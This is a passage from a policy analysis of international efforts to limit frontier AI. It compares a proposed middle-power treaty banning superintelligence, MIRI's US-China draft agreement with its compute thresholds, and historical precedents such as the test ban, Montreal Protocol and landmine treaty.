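Third countries have tried something like this before. In April 1962 eight non-aligned countries, among them India, Brazil and Sweden, gave the United States and the Soviet Union a plan for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. A commission of scientists would collect data from seismic stations and ask governments to explain suspicious tremors. Both powers accepted the plan as a basis for talks, then disagreed over whether a government would have to admit inspectors. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but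 not underground tests. A first AI agreement might be similarly limited to what each side can see from outside, such as published models, chip deliveries and large new data centres.

### Research that both sides have agreed on

Later work on the test ban is a more hopeful example. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva disarmament conference formed a group of seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries. They spent two decades comparing methods and running joint trials, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted much of their monitoring system. The United States and China have signed but not ratified the treaty, though both host monitoring stations.

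The nearest equivalent in AI is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. They sorted the work into assessing a system's risks, building systems trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after release. They also argued that competitors share an interest in some of this research, as rival aircraft makers do in preventing crashes.

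The Consensus commits no government to anything, and scientists from both countries might have agreed on most of it without Singapore's help. It is still useful in practice, because negotiators who want to define a dangerous ability will find researchers on both sides who already use the same terms, and its list includes work on verification that neither government needs to finance alone. But this kind of work is slow, and Burnham has given himself eleven months where the seismologists had twenty years.

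On the fifth test, the Call and the Compact are the most promising efforts so far, because countries from both groupings have endorsed one text and a G20 president wants to take a similar one to both leaders. However, neither Washington nor Beijing is yet known to have accepted a third country's test result. On the first test, Britain is a less reassuring case than the Pax Silica members that signed the Call. It led on frontier safety in 2023, but it later joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and it did not sign the Call. Its closeness to Washington also gives its institute access to American laboratories. China would find a more neutral country easier to trust, but that country would probably have much less to show it.

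## Proposals for a treaty started by middle powers

The Call and the Manchester Compact can go only as far as the United States and China allow. Under a more radical proposal, middle powers would first sign a binding treaty among themselves, then put those two countries at a disadvantage if they stay out. The treaty would aim to stop every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

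### A ban that starts without the superpowers

One of the proposal's drafters, summarising it on the online forum LessWrong as eva b, argues that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and that none of them can stop it alone. Many would therefore take what the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager", siding with one superpower in the hope that it will still respect their sovereignty once nobody can resist it. Even a superpower that respected it might lose control of the superintelligence it built, and its allies could do nothing about that. The drafters conclude that most middle powers would be safer if nobody built superintelligence.

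The treaty would put pressure on non-members in stages. Once it took effect, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of their AI services. Members would also agree on red lines for AI research and development and set the penalty for crossing each one, so non-members would know the consequences in advance. As a non-member's work became more dangerous, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off economically. Because all members would act at the same time, the country could not single out one government for moving first.

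The treaty would rely on a separate verification framework, such as the one in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to count chips and inspect data centres. The penalties in the middle powers' treaty are meant to push other countries into that framework.

As a last resort, members could treat the most dangerous projects as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This is the legally weakest part of the proposal. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs, but governments have long disagreed about how far that covers attacks that have not yet begun. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it, so a promise by members not to object to one another's strikes would not make a strike on an American or Chinese data centre lawful.

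### Who would have to sign

These measures would not begin until the signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population. A government could therefore sign early to show its willingness, with little risk of facing a superpower's anger in a coalition too small to matter. The drafters consider 20 per cent large enough to hurt and still achievable without a superpower's help at the start.

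The International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecasts, charted by country in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put world output at about $128 trillion, so members would need a combined output of about $25.6 trillion. The United Nations' latest population estimates, from its 2024 revision, put the world population at 8.09 billion in mid-2023, so members would need a combined population of about 1.62 billion.

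| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 29.9% | 9.4% | No |
| The same six and India | 33.1% | 27.2% | Yes |
| The same six and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 33.8% | 21.4% | Yes |
| EU and India | 21.0% | 23.3% | Yes |
| The 20 countries that signed the Call | 15.8% | 6.0% | No |
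| Those 20 and the rest of the EU | 25.3% | 9.5% | No |

The output threshold is easier to meet than the population threshold, since the EU and Japan would pass it by themselves. The six rich members in the first row have 761 million people, which is 857 million too few. India has 1.44 billion and could close the gap alone. Without India, adding Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria would still leave the group about 100 million short, so a fourth large country such as Brazil would also have to join. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have all signed the WAICO agreement.

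The EU and India could start the treaty with two signatures, but they would only narrowly meet the output threshold. If their currencies fell by about 6 per cent against the dollar, their share of output would drop back below 20 per cent, so the treaty would need to fix the figures on a set date.

India is therefore close to a swing actor in the strict sense, and it could ask for concessions in return for signing. Russia did so with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36 per cent, refused to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified it in November 2004, six months after the EU agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. Judging by its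 requests so far, India would probably ask for computing power, technology or money. But India has preferred voluntary measures for AI and has not even signed the Call, so it may not sign a treaty even if offered these.

The Call's signatories fall short on both counts. The European Commission's president signed, but that does not commit France, Italy or Poland. Even with the whole EU, the group would have less than a tenth of the world's population. Most of these governments have not made testing mandatory in their own law, which would be a much smaller step than an embargo.

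The threshold is also a poor measure of leverage. The four main chipmaking suppliers, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have about 7 per cent of world output and less than 3 per cent of its people. They would fail the test by a wide margin, although they could stop AI chip production within months. The EU and India together would pass it, though they include only one of the four, the Netherlands. Taiwan could not easily sign, because few governments recognise it as a state. The population rule makes more sense as a safeguard of legitimacy, because it prevents a club of rich countries from starting a ban for everyone.

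### MIRI's draft, which begins with Washington and Beijing

MIRI, a Californian research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the United States and China move first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect that a coalition led by both countries could attract nearly every other state, or hold back those that refused.

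According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, limits far below current practice. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models.

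Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site. A cluster of 16 running at the speed assumed in section 1, 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the level at which training is banned. Small clusters could therefore stay private without much danger for now. A technical body could lower the thresholds as training methods improved, and the draft restricts research that would make training much more efficient.

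The United States and China would form an Executive Council that makes decisions unanimously, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run on site. A member could demand an inspection at short notice. A member that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and help remove its own capacity to build superintelligence before leaving. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt this immediately. It describes a path through joint promises, secure channels between officials, advance notice of large training runs and trials of verification. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resemble the early steps on this path.

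Middle powers would join this plan late and mostly as suppliers. The council could expand to include states with particular leverage over AI, and MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players because of their place in the chip supply chain. Countries such as India and Brazil have spent years demanding a larger part in writing the rules, but they would have to give information about every sizeable cluster to a body in which they, unlike the United States and China, had no veto.

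Both plans would penalise countries that stay out by denying them chips, putting up barriers to their AI services, imposing sanctions and, at the extreme, using force. MIRI's plan also offers rewards for joining, including use of the coalition's computers for approved purposes and help with monitoring costs, which burden small countries most. The plans differ mainly in who would bear the penalties. MIRI's would fall on a few countries that had yet to join, while the middle powers' would fall at first on the two largest economies, which produce 42 per cent of the world's output.

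One rule in MIRI's draft treaty would give middle powers some influence through their engineers abroad. Members would forbid their people, as well as their companies, to work on banned research anywhere in the world. The middle-power proposal would borrow the part of the draft that contains this rule. India would not gain by stopping its engineers from leaving (Section 4), but under such a treaty it could prosecute an Indian researcher in California who joined a banned project. Some researchers would probably change citizenship to stay on such projects.

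The middle-power treaty is meant to end with both the United States and China as members, which is where MIRI's proposal begins. If the six rich members and India formed the coalition, it would have 33 per cent of world output. If China then joined, the share would rise to 50 per cent, and the United States would face an embargo by half the world economy. If the United States joined instead, the coalition would have 59 per cent and China would be alone. Each of the two countries could badly damage the other by joining first, and would know that the other could do the same.

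A superpower that joined would have to stop its own programme as well. China would sacrifice less than it might seem, because although American companies would keep their better existing models, China would stop falling further behind. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead. Washington would therefore see a Chinese signature on a middle-power treaty as a hostile act. The coalition's American allies might then leave just as it became strong enough to work.

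MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that the two countries should cooperate against a danger that could destroy both, however deep their mistrust. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to start by banning superintelligence at home. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban, admits that the US government has very little interest in international cooperation.

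### Could the members hold together?

Washington could threaten members of the coalition one at a time or offer each a private exemption, and the first to leave would get the best terms. In 2024 the United States bought nearly $1.4 trillion of goods from the six rich members and sold them about $980 billion. These figures measure sales, not final losses, and a shortage of memory chips or photoresist would do far more harm than the value of the lost sales suggests. Still, if trade stopped completely, the six would initially lose more sales than the United States. Canada would suffer most, because it sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States.

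The United States has previously pressed other governments to make exceptions to treaties it opposed or to withdraw from them. After the International Criminal Court began work in 2002, Washington persuaded around 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to it, and suspended military aid to dozens that refused. The court survived, but some of the governments that made this promise were its own members. In 2020, American officials urged states that had ratified a treaty banning nuclear weapons to withdraw. None did, but membership required little of them.

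The first version of the middle-power treaty does not deal with US pressure on members to leave, as its drafters acknowledge. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that do. To work, a penalty would have to be worse than whatever Washington threatened. Members would then be punishing a friendly government for giving in to blackmail, which few parliaments would approve.

Members would also lose access to technology. When the treaty took effect, the best American and Chinese models would all come from non-members. If members strictly limited imports, they would be imposing something close to the American cut-off of June 2026 on themselves indefinitely. The United States would probably respond by withholding Nvidia's chips.

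The losses could grow with time. Forethought argues that much of the profit from AI may go to the owners of factories, brands and expertise rather than to AI developers, and that most of these owners are outside the United States. If so, middle powers have a lot to gain from buying American AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Leicht thinks that their wish for technological sovereignty already leaves them on a "permanent periphery". An embargo on both leaders would push them further out.

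The drafters argue that a government would accept these losses only if it believed the alternative was worse. They think superficial support would not survive American pressure, but a government would be hard to tempt if it expected superintelligence to end its country's independence even in the best case. This fear matters because a minister can have it without expecting human extinction. Scher and colleagues similarly note that people may support a halt because they worry about unemployment or war.

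Such strong conviction is rare so far. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned about extinction and asked for binding limits, but neither government has adopted a ban. Forethought shares the fear of domination but would have middle powers help the United States win. A government's choice between that strategy and a treaty depends mainly on whether it thinks Washington would keep a promise after it no longer needed its allies, and whether anyone could control the technology by then. Even the June cut-off did not drive allies away from Washington.

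There may also be too little time. If American or Chinese leaders thought that superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of lasting dominance. The drafters agree that sanctions alone might fail then, but argue that they could at least slow the work until middle powers had prepared a military deterrent, which they think would have a good chance of success. That is hard to believe of countries that depend on the United States for their defence. The escalating penalties might even speed up the race at first, since a leading country that saw the coalition approaching 20 per cent would have a reason to stockpile chips and finish early.

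### What earlier treaties did

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for the trade measures. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, and it took effect in January 1989. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Its activation rule required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, so the treaty could not start without the largest consumers. An equivalent rule for AI would be based on computing power, and no group of middle powers could come near two thirds of the world's total.

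The United States wanted the Montreal Protocol and threatened trade restrictions of its own while European producers hesitated. The threat to outsiders was credible because the largest markets were members from the start. Large developing countries still held out for financial help, so in 1990 members created a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries switch chemicals, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. An AI coalition that needed India's 1.44 billion people would do well to make a similar offer.

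The Ottawa treaty on landmines shows what middle powers can do without the great powers. In 1996, talks within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty whose members decide by consensus, produced only restrictions on mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. That December, 122 governments signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the open trade in them has almost disappeared.

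The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty, which has no trade penalty for staying out. The treaty worked because much of the harm came from mines that members owned, sold or laid. Most frontier AI development, however, takes place in the United States and China, which would be outside a middle-power ban. The landmine treaty was also easier to keep while members felt safe. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw, and they left between December 2025 and February 2026. Three of the five signed the Call.

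Even this treaty, known for its speed, took 29 months from Canada's invitation to its entry into force. If the computing power used in the largest AI training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow about 28-fold in 29 months.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer match, but its record is discouraging. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and it is not known to have eliminated any warheads. The Netherlands opposed the treaty because of its NATO obligations. It would face the same conflict over an AI treaty aimed at the United States, and it would be the hardest member to replace because ASML is Dutch.

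Supporters of the nuclear ban wanted to make the weapons shameful and never expected an immediate effect on arsenals. A treaty against superintelligence might similarly make the technology shameful to the engineers, investors and customers of AI companies. Caballero-Anthony (2026) argues in *A World Rearmed* that arms control now falls to middle powers and regional coalitions, through norms and quiet diplomacy rather than grand treaties. A small AI treaty could plausibly work this way, but shame changes behavior slowly.

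Ireland first raised the idea of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1961, but no binding treaty followed until after the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Middle powers helped to secure its promises on civil nuclear power and disarmament.

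In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which signed and left. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the non-proliferation treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number down, and adds that a single superintelligence outside an AI treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, an AI treaty with four such exceptions would be a failure.

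The nuclear-armed parties to the treaty mostly wanted to keep others from acquiring nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would instead require the countries leading in AI to give up something they want but do not yet have. That may be easier, since no army depends on superintelligence, or harder, since each leading country can still hope to be the only one to build it.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

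The Geneva forum that Canada bypassed in 1996 is still where governments discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

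Like Canada before them, middle powers that want a treaty on these weapons can now either stay in a forum that includes the main military powers and may produce a weak text, or leave and write a strong one without those powers. Middle powers seeking limits on frontier AI would face the same choice sooner, because the gap between the leaders and everyone else is wider in AI than in drones.

### A smaller treaty with the same trigger

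A much more modest agreement could use the activation rule. Members could promise that, once they together produced 20 per cent of world output, each would admit only AI services whose developers had passed common tests and agreed to report serious incidents. The EU and Japan could start this without India. The requirement would treat members' own companies and foreign ones alike, so it would be easier to defend under trade law than a ban on outsiders. Based on the figures in section 5, a large developer would lose far more by leaving Europe than by taking the tests, so it would probably comply.

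Such a treaty would not prevent superintelligence, because it would not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, a gap the EU's rules may also have. But its members would risk a dispute over testing rather than a trade war with countries that make up 42 per cent of the world economy, and Washington and Beijing would have a text that countries buying their companies' AI had already adopted.

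The full ban is the riskiest plan any middle power has considered on the fourth test, a sharper race, because its penalties would begin while the leading countries still had time to speed up. Middle powers have a more promising role on the third test. If MIRI is right that a halt between the United States and China would last only a couple of years without other countries' help, the two would need those countries to keep chips and training out of havens, and middle powers could require a share in writing the rules in return.
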